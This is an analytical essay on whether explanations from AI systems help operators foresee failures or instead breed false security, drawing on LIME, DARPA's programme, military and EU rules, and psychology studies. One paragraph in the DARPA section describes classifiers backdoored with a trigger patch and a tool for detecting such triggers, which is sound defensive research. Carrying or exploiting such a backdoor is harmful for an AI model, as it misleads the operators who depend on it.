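# Do AI explanations help human operators predict failures, or give them false security?

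## What operators are shown and what they need to predict

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who build, use or supervise them. It became widely known largely through a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2017 to 2021. Demand for explanations has since spread beyond research. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Department of Defense both name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI in weapons, and European data protection law contains a right to explanation, though lawyers dispute its scope. These demands rest on the expectation that people who can see why a system produced an output will be better at telling when it is about to go wrong. Critics doubt this. Wood (2024) argued in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations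 mainly serve engineers and may mislead the soldiers who deploy a system. The same doubt arises in medicine, industry and the everyday use of language models.

Operators are the people who use or supervise an AI system while it works, as opposed to the engineers who build and repair it. An operator with long experience of one system is a handler, by analogy with the handler of a working dog.

A security officer might watch camera feeds with the help of an image-recognition system that flags a man near a gate as a threat. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the human reviews the footage, sees that the person carries no weapon, and the matter ends there. If the system also explained its flag, the screen might show a heatmap with a bright patch over the man's right hand, which holds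 a phone. The patch might help the officer reject this flag. It might also teach the officer that the system confuses phones with guns, so that the officer expects the next such flag. Or it might do neither and leave the officer more at ease with the system, since a sensible guard would look at hands too.

### Kinds of explanation

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested people on a program small enough to illustrate every common kind of explanation. The program takes a restaurant review, looks up a score for each word in a published list, and adds the scores. It labels the review positive if the total is above zero and negative otherwise, which leads it to mislabel "Wasn't good..." as positive.

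A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and is often shown as a heatmap. Here the heatmap would mostly highlight "good". A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In this case, replacing "good" with "awful" would make the label negative. That explanation is accurate, but it doesn't reveal that the program mishandles contractions and negation.

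An explanation by similar examples shows the case alongside others that received the same output. The program also labelled "Average food at best." and "There are better restaurants..." positive, and a reader who sees all three together may well work out that it counts pleasant words and ignores how the sentence uses them. In a self-explanation, a language model explains its own answer in writing, either before or after giving it. The word-counting program cannot do this, but a language model doing the same job might write "The reviewer's tone is favourable overall", a fluent sentence that may have little to do with how the model computed the label.

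Another option is to skip the separate explanation and use a model simple enough to read directly. The review program is one, because anyone with the word list can do the sum by hand and get the same answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, calls such models intrinsically interpretable and contrasts them with post-hoc methods, which engineers apply to a model after training it. Haag also separates local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves in general. This second distinction matters to operators because a local explanation, such as the heatmap over the man's hand, concerns only a flag that has already gone up, and the officer has to generalise from it to the next one.

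### Opacity and faithfulness

People need explanations of AI systems mainly because they cannot follow how the systems work, a problem called opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowing its results. A system can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traced opacity to deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. Müller classifies it by who lacks the knowledge. Sometimes only the user does, as when a bank could give its reasons but chooses not to. In other cases experts lack it too, and in the worst case no expert could ever obtain it.

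Most operators are in a worse position than the experts. Wood and Rebera point out that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice, because it has too many parts for anyone to inspect or because its makers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. *Update Opacity* (2026) names the resulting problem, that users cannot keep track of how a system has changed. A single update can make what an operator has learned about a system out of date.

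A system can be opaque and still be predictable. If someone hid the review program's word list, the program would become opaque to its users, but a person who had watched it label a few hundred reviews could probably still guess most of its answers.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the model's decision process, and separates it from whether the explanation is useful to the person who receives it. A complete printout of a neural network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would help no operator, while a neat sentence about the reviewer's tone might persuade everyone and be false. Schuff and colleagues chose their plain program partly because its word scores are the decision rule, so a heatmap of them has to be faithful. Operators have no such guarantee with a large neural network.

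### In, on and off the loop

How much an explanation can help also depends on the operator's control over the system. Wood distinguishes three positions. A person in the loop controls at least part of what the system does, such as by approving each decision. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can override it. When people are off the loop, nobody supervises the system while it runs, so they can receive an explanation only before it starts or after it finishes.

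The labels describe how oversight is arranged but do not guarantee that the person can exercise it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that some weapons with a human on the loop were effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision was so limited. Wood and Rebera list several reasons a supervisor may fail to step in. Events may move too fast, as in high-frequency trading. The supervisor may understand the system poorly or suffer from automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system's output and check it too little. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

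### What there is to predict

"Predicting the system" can mean predicting what it will do in an unknown environment or predicting what it will do given a particular input. The second is what matters here. In a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which Wood discusses, Holland Michel imagines an autonomous drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is thoroughly reliable, the people who launch it cannot know what it will do, because they do not know what it will encounter. Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers sent into the same tunnels, and of the simplest deterministic computer.

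This account of what operators need is surely right. An operator can't foresee tomorrow's first restaurant review, but one who knows that the program will label "Wasn't good..." positive whenever it appears can set such reviews aside for a human reader, or decline to use the program on complaints at all. Knowing how a system will respond to a given kind of input also helps the security officer decide which flags to check again and a commander decide where not to send the drone.

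### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A study can report that explanations "helped" and mean any of four things by it.

One thing operators need to predict is the system's output for a new input. Researchers call the ability to do this simulatability, and usually test it by comparing people's guesses with and without explanations.

Perceived predictability is how well people feel they can predict the system, whatever their real accuracy. Schuff and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire that included items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They showed 200 people twenty of the review program's outputs, half of them wrong, then asked them to predict its outputs on new sentences. People who had seen heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who had seen bar charts of the same numbers, but the two groups' accuracy did not detectably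 differ. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people predicted less accurately but did not feel any less able to predict the program. Higher ratings were associated with somewhat better predictions in a flexible statistical model, but the plain correlation between the two was only 0.05.

Catching an error is also different from predicting one. The officer at the gate caught a mistake that nobody had predicted by looking at the footage. A trainee radiologist, on the other hand, might learn to predict quite reliably that a system will call a certain kind of shadow a tumour, without knowing whether it is one. Predicting what the system will do helps an operator catch an error only if the operator also has some independent way to judge the right answer.

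The most commonly reported outcome is the average accuracy of person and system together. It is also the outcome that misleads most easily, because it can rise while operators catch fewer of the system's errors. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. An operator who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accepts 80% of each. The operator therefore accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and overrules 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 68. If explanations then reassure the operator enough to accept 90% of answers, still without telling right from wrong, the score rises to 74 but the number of errors caught falls to 2.

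Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general rule. If the system is right with probability *p* and the operator accepts a share *a* of its outputs blindly, the expected score is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Whenever *p* is above one half, this rises with *a*. The blind operator therefore does best by accepting everything, at which point the score equals the system's own and the operator contributes nothing. An operator who learned to recognise some of the errors could reach the same 74 by a very different road:

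| Operator's behaviour | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Errors caught (of 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of outputs blindly | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts 90% of outputs blindly | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Accepts 80% of right outputs and half of wrong ones | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The score also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in supervision. Raising blind acceptance from 80% to 90% saves 8 correct outputs from being overruled but lets 2 more errors through. If a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless override, the operator with the higher score does more harm overall. A missed error that leaves a man wrongly flagged at a gate seems to exceed that threshold.

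In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but overruled less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Each group was four to five points more accurate than it would have been if it had accepted advice at the same rate but at random. The fuller display therefore made people agree with the AI considerably more often but barely improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Most of the drop in overruling wrong advice was associated with the separate verdicts, and explanations alone had no measurable effect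 on it.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when assistance helps in some cases and hurts in others, so it cannot show whether explanations help people supervise. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of AI assistance helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, with no overall gain in accuracy.

### False security

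Operators have false security when they overestimate their ability to foresee or catch a system's failures. A study therefore has to measure both their confidence and their actual ability. For example, the operator in the second row of the table might believe that such supervision would reveal about 10 of the system's 20 errors, when it would reveal only 2. An explanation produces false security when it widens this gap.

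Higher confidence alone does not prove that explanations give people false security. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, and adding an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate, which is the pattern critics fear. In another, which used questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model were associated with the highest rate of recovery from the AI's errors, so people who had them had some reason to be more confident. People can also have false security without explanations. Those who faced the noisy review program were given none and still failed to notice how much harder it had become to predict.

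False security also differs from overreliance. A tired nurse who accepts a hundred alerts without checking them, knowing that a few must be wrong, is overrelying on the system but has no false sense of security.

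## The case that explanations make AI systems more predictable

Tesla's driving software once mistook a full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, uses the incident to show why opacity matters to the people who rely on a system. The mistake was easy to understand afterwards, since the moon has roughly the right shape and colour, but it was hard to anticipate. Buijsman argues that people generally find such weaknesses only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the systems well enough to predict them.

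An operator who knows only that a system is right 95% of the time can expect about fifty errors in a thousand cases, but doesn't know which cases they will be. Some philosophers, including Durán and Jongsma, argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. Buijsman answers that in high-risk work a person usually reviews the system's output before the final decision, and has to know when to accept it.

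### From an explanation to a forecast

The argument is that an explanation reveals the criterion behind an output. The operator adds this criterion to a mental model of how the system behaves, and uses it to predict what the system will do in new situations. For instance, a driver who learns that the driving software looks for a round amber patch above the road should be wary of a low moon or a round amber shop sign ahead.

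To forecast a failure, the operator also has to know the right answer, because the system fails wherever its criterion gives a different one. An operator who knows only the right answers, like the security officer, can catch an error once it is on the screen, but one who also knows the criterion can name kinds of input that will cause errors before the system processes any of them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases its case for explanations on this combination. People usually know something about their own field, and they can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction if they understand the reasoning behind it.

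On this view, an explanation can make even a wrong output reassuring. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a neural network had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They thought this should raise people's trust in the network, because it showed that the network was not behaving unreasonably. Their argument is plausible, since a person who has seen that explanation can expect the network to confuse other instruments with similar necks, and errors are easier to deal with when people can predict them.

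Buijsman adds a more general argument. Most philosophical accounts of explanation hold that someone who grasps an explanation of a thing can predict it better. People also demand reasons from one another when the stakes are high, which they probably wouldn't do if it didn't help. But Buijsman concedes that in several studies feature scores and counterfactuals did not make people any better at predicting a system's outputs, and infers that current methods have failed to make the systems less opaque. This keeps the principle intact, but if only things that improve prediction count as explanations, the principle is true by definition, and it remains an open question whether engineers can give operators anything that qualifies.

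### The wolf and husky classifier

The best-known demonstration comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced a method called LIME for explaining the outputs of any classifier, meaning any system that sorts inputs into categories. To explain an output for a photograph, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with random patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the results by minimising

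Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for the altered copy *z*, and π(*z*) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of patches in *g* keeps the explanation short. The user sees the patches that did most to produce the output, with the rest of the picture greyed out.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" on 60 further photographs whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

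The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier mislabeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

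| Students (of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Did not trust it | 17 | 24 |
| Named snow or background as a possible criterion | 12 | 25 |

For predicting failures, the rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who named the snow matters more than the fall in trust. A student who knows that the classifier relies on snow can predict that it will call a husky on a ski slope a wolf. Distrust alone isn't enough to make that prediction, and at least five of the 17 students who distrusted the classifier at the start had not named the snow. The final numbers also imply that at least one student named the snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

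The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask the students to predict outputs for new photographs, so it is an inference, though an easy one, that they could have done so. No comparison group looked at the ten photographs a second time without explanations, and answering the same questions twice may itself make people more suspicious. Twelve students had already thought of the snow before seeing explanations, based on only two errors. The flaw was also unusually easy to describe, because the classifier relied on a single misleading cue that has a common name.

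In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to showing that people can forecast failure. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% right on unseen posts from the same collection. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. On web pages from elsewhere, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. When the researchers removed many of these misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original collection but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

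Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. These recruits saw explanations from both versions side by side and were good at predicting which would do better on real web pages, while the test scores favored the worse one. A buyer choosing between two systems needs that prediction, but an operator already has the system and needs to know which cases it will get wrong.

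### The human-factors argument

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, came to a similar view through decades of work on automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military teams of people and AI systems, defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The definition draws on the idea of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley described as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The report notes that a later review by Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. For someone who oversees an AI system, the system is part of the situation, so situation awareness includes projecting the system's future behaviour.

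The committee distinguishes a live display, which shows what a system is doing, from an explanation, which gives the reasons for a past action or recommendation. It believes operators who are short of time will decide mainly from the live display, while explanations will improve the mental models they bring to later situations. An explanation can also inform the decision at hand, but only if operators have time to study it. This claim is more careful than the usual one for heatmaps. On this view, an explanation is a form of training, so a fair test would focus more on the operator's next hundred cases than on the case explained.

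The committee also expects operators to need explanations more with AI than with older automation, because systems that keep learning leave operators' mental models out of date. This also weakens the case for explanations, because what operators learn from them goes out of date too. The committee therefore calls for research on quick ways to show operators how and when a system's behaviour has changed. For a system that its makers update often, showing these changes could well be more useful than explaining another single output.

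### DARPA's programme

DARPA tried to turn the mental-model argument into working systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the programme's goal as AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions users have about AI systems, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme was meant for people such as intelligence analysts deciding which of a system's leads to follow, and operators of autonomous vehicles who must understand how a vehicle makes decisions to use it well on the next mission.

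Eleven of the programme's teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that came with explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hinder them. The finding most favourable to the programme's aims was that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, which is when an operator most needs help. However, Turek gives no figures for this finding, and "helpful" could refer to any of several outcomes.

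Two of the projects in Turek's summary directly concern prediction. In one, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a system that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images by showing radiologists similar images from its training. The radiologists were better at predicting the system's answer than at diagnosing the condition. They had evidently learned something about the system, but the comparison does not show how much of that came from the examples.

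The other project dealt with sabotage. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that it goes wrong whenever a certain trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the picture. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that lets a person generate altered images, guess at possible triggers and test them. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detectors did alone. The explanation tool helped people find a failure before it happened in use, but they were doing an engineer's job, with time to experiment on the classifier, which few operators have.

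Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers said they had found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. They considered careful user studies essential and thought much work remained on measuring whether an explanation is effective. The psychology team had set out to build a computational model of explanation but produced only descriptive ones. After four years, DARPA had a large collection of techniques and some encouraging cases, but no general rule for when an explanation will let an operator foresee a failure.

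### What official bodies ask for

Official bodies still adopted the language of explanation. They mostly ask that people understand a system and be able to step in, and are much less definite about whether explanations are the way to achieve this.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Prediction and explanation are separate conditions, and both concern the weapon's effects. A military could arguably meet them by testing the weapon thoroughly and tightly limiting where it operates, without explaining why it selected a particular target. The ICRC (2026) later extended the wording to a weapon's "functioning and effects", which comes closer to requiring an explanation of how the system works.

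The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this clause, personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the system need not provide explanations to them. The clause also does not specify that these personnel are operators. A separate clause requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the system will perform and which are left to them.

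The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already demanded understandable interfaces, but the corresponding passage had no clause on explainability. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023), linked the new wording to the rise of deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain. The wording may change again, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

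The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. They must also describe its technical means of providing information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such means can still comply if deployers can interpret the output in some other way.

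*Article 14*, in the same European Commission text, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations and to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. This list nearly describes a good operator, and interpretation tools appear in it only as an example of something to take into account. The start dates given for *Article 13* are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

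### What has to be true for the argument to work

An explanation must be faithful to the model to improve an operator's forecasts. If a heatmap highlights snow but the classifier relies on something else, the operator will expect failures in the wrong situations. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten known features for any input, and found that it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also described cases where LIME must fail. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", highlighting patches of the image cannot explain why, because the colour is everywhere. It is harder to establish whether feature attributions are faithful for large neural networks, and results from simple classifiers are not enough to do so.

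The operator also has to read and understand the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues made this easy in the religion experiment by showing people only six documents with six highlighted words each, but an operator with a queue of alerts has less patience. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information still led people to trust a system more, so an operator can react to an explanation without learning anything from it.

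The lesson must then apply to new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that LIME describes a classifier only near one input, and that a feature that matters there may not matter elsewhere. The wolf classifier was an easy case because it used the same criterion for every photograph. For less uniform systems, they proposed showing people a small set of explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible without repetition. People who saw such a set picked the better religion classifier more often than people who saw a random set. An operator might therefore learn more from a dozen well-chosen explanations before a shift than from one attached to every alert.

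Finally, the operator needs time to act on the forecast. Revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. A person monitoring such a system may not have time to read why it chose a target before it acts. Some researchers cited by the National Academies committee conclude that operators in fast-moving settings should get explanations beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. Such an explanation can prevent a failure only if the operator remembers it and recognises the next case it applies to.

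## The case that explanations give handlers false security

Wood thinks most explanations in combat will arrive too late or take too long to read, and that the rest may do harm by making soldiers and their commanders overconfident. On this view, soldiers need to know when a weapon will and won't work properly, and they can know this without knowing why. Missiles that home in on enemy radar have been in service for decades, mostly without AI. Training teaches soldiers which situations are likely to cause an accident with such a missile, but not how to repair or redesign one.

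Wood limits the argument to armed forces that try in good faith to follow the laws of war, and to systems that do not keep learning once deployed. Wood also assumes developers have looked hard for problems and tested the system in many conditions. Such a system will be generally predictable, but it can still surprise people because no training covers every scene from every angle in all weather. The dispute is over what helps people foresee these surprises.

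### Explanations during a mission

Wood concludes that explanations have "zero value during deployments" of weapons that operate with humans off the loop. Commanders could ask for explanations before deployment, but the system's decisions may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature, the light and much else. A list of everything that might matter would be too long to use, and a shorter one might leave out the combination of conditions that the weapon encounters.

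Wood's objection is too hasty. A commander who learns that a target classifier relies on snow has learned something about every snowy scene and does not need a list of them. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even a small set of well-chosen explanations helped people pick the better of two classifiers. The objection is much stronger for systems whose errors follow no such simple rule.

People who are in or on the loop can at least see an explanation in time to act, but Wood thinks it will be either incomplete or too slow to read. A heatmap over a man's hand takes a second to read, but it leaves out the dusk and the camera angle, which may also have affected the output. An account that included everything would take longer to read than combat allows, and might require computer science training to follow. Explanations can also be wrong or uninformative. One system's heatmaps for "husky" and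 "transverse flute", for example, looked almost the same. Soldiers who have seen a system do well and have come to treat its explanations as justifications may not notice a bad one.

Wood allows that engineers may solve these design problems in time. The central worry is about what happens if they succeed.

### What good explanations might lead people to assume

Suppose the security officer moves to another site, where a different company's system also draws heatmaps. The screens look alike, so the officer and the employer may assume that the old training still applies. But the new system might mistake umbrellas for rifles when it rains, and the officer's experience would give them no reason to expect this. Wood calls the mistaken assumption "one training fits all".

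Wood makes the best point in this argument, which is that newcomers do not know which explanations to doubt. An experienced operator who sees a man's hand highlighted might remember that the system often confuses phones with guns, whereas a newcomer sees only that the highlight is in a sensible place. Judging an explanation may therefore take much of the familiarity with the system that the explanation was supposed to replace. If so, an armed force would be wrong to assume that anyone can spot a mistake by reading the explanations carefully, without close experience of the system.

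Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box". Officials would take the presence of explanations as proof that a system is fit to use, and deploy it without anyone who can reliably predict what it will do. Current guidance leaves some room for this. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes a lack of clear guidelines on how far commanders must understand their systems. A purchaser can check in a few minutes that a product has an explanation feature, but finding out whether soldiers understand the product takes much longer. However, the European AI Act and the American directive on autonomous weapons make demands that an explanation feature alone would not meet. Wood gives no example of an armed force that cut training because a system provided explanations, so the worry is still a guess, though a reasonable one, about how institutions will behave.

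The case against explanations for handlers doesn't extend to engineers. Wood thinks engineers should build in explanations wherever they can, because explanations speed up development and make it easier to find out what went wrong after a failure. An engineer can spend a week on one strange output, so the same heatmap could help an engineer but mislead a handler.

### The dog and its handler

Wood proposes that soldiers treat an opaque AI system less like a tool and more like a combat assault dog. Each system, or small group of linked systems, would have a dedicated handler, ideally someone who had worked with it since its training. Nobody can know exactly why a dog does what it does, but a well-trained dog is still very predictable to its handler. The handler's job is to recognise when the dog may do something unexpected and when it will reliably misbehave.

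Wood expects an animal psychologist to be far worse than a dog's handler at predicting what the dog will do next, even if the psychologist knows what drives dogs in general and what drives that particular dog in combat. If Wood is right, people can understand the reasons behind behaviour without being good at predicting it.

Wood's main example is a pet dog called Buddy, who sniffs in six ways that Wood can tell apart. Buddy may be exploring, looking for a place to go to the toilet, following the scent of a female dog, checking whether there is food, hunting for food he knows is there, or looking for something disgusting to roll in. The differences matter because some human food can kill a dog, so when Buddy has found food Wood has to put him on the leash at once. Wood could write a guide for a stranger, explaining that the sniffing gets faster and more frantic when there is food about, but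 the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Wood also relies on cues that no written guide could include, because Wood cannot say what they are.

Buddy illustrates well why an explanation may be useless to someone who doesn't know what normal behaviour looks like, but he is weaker evidence that handlers predict better. Wood reports no experiment with dogs or AI systems, and dog owners can be wrong about their dogs. The feeling of knowing what an animal will do is perceived predictability, which critics also warn about in people who have seen heatmaps, and it needs the same checking. Someone could film Buddy sniffing, stop each clip before the outcome, and compare Wood's guesses with those of strangers who had read the guide. There is little military evidence for the claim that explanations help, either. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that people assume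 AI labels on a screen will reduce battlefield errors, with little empirical evidence that they do.

The psychologist analogy also makes the wrong comparison for deciding what to put on a screen. It compares a handler without explanations to an outsider who has them, but an armed force could give the handler explanations too. Wood accepts that this might help a good team further. The remaining disagreement is about whether explanations add to a handler's skill or gradually replace it, which the analogy cannot settle.

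### Why an explanation might reassure people too much

Psychologists have studied two effects that could produce the false security Wood fears. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale and then rated 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain the items, participants rated their understanding lower than before.

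Participants overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about what they know of procedures and facts. This gives Wood some indirect support. An operator who has studied heatmaps is likely to think "I know how this works", which is the kind of judgment people get wrong. A handler who thinks "I know how to work with this" is judging something closer to a procedure, which people do more accurately. But *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, so a skilled handler could also overrate their grasp of the mechanism.

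Rozenblit and Keil asked people about familiar objects, whereas operators receive explanations of an unfamiliar system, which may strengthen the illusion of understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding after receiving an explanation. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were using feature attributions for single outputs. These users felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that the illusion could grow when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A fluent self-explanation from a language model seems well suited to cause that mistake.

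All these findings concern how well people think they understand something, which does not by itself show false security. Someone who badly overrates their knowledge of can openers can still predict what one will do. The illusion becomes dangerous only if the operator relies on that imagined understanding to decide which outputs to check. It may also be fairly easy to correct, since people became more modest about their understanding after trying to write an explanation. Trainers could ask operators to explain a system before trusting them to supervise it.

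A reason can also persuade people even if it contains no information. In one experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

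*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. It called such empty reasons placebic explanations, after medical placebos. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the app used the details to work out things like calorie needs, and also saw how certain the recommendation was.

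| Explanations shown (10 people per group) | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Felt they had understood how it processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Real | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who read explanations that told them nothing about the app felt they had understood it, compared with six of the ten who read real explanations. A gap of two means little in groups this small, but in both groups far more people felt they had understood the app than in the group that saw no explanation.

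The salad figures are less convincing than they look. The supposedly empty explanation at lunch included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. Some participants mentioned this promise, and the four in that group who chose salad wanted the best outcome for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to an empty "because". Salad was not a wrong answer either, since the mother was willing to eat it if it made enough difference. The app was also a mock-up with no real algorithm, so the experiment could not test whether people overestimated their ability to predict one.

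Eiband and colleagues suggest repeating the test with high-risk decisions, such as those in medicine, because people may be less easily satisfied there. Even at low stakes, the effect does not always appear. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw bogus explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation. People who have their own opinion of a song may ignore the advice because the reason given is poor, and an experienced soldier might do the same.

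These studies make false security plausible but do not show that it is common. Eiband and colleagues conclude that future experiments should compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to what an explanation said or merely to its presence.

### How far software resembles a dog

Wood admits that dogs and AI systems differ in many ways, but thinks the similarities matter more here. Both are reliable after enough training, can act unexpectedly, and are opaque to their handlers. But some of the differences affect whether a handler could learn to read software the way Wood reads Buddy.

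People and dogs are both social mammals, and people have bred dogs to live and work with them for thousands of years. A person can easily understand all of Buddy's reasons for sniffing. The wolf classifier had no comparable motives, so imagining what it "wanted" would not have helped. A handler could still learn from repeated mistakes that the classifier relied on snow. It would be much harder to learn to predict failures that depend on details people do not notice, even after long experience with the system.

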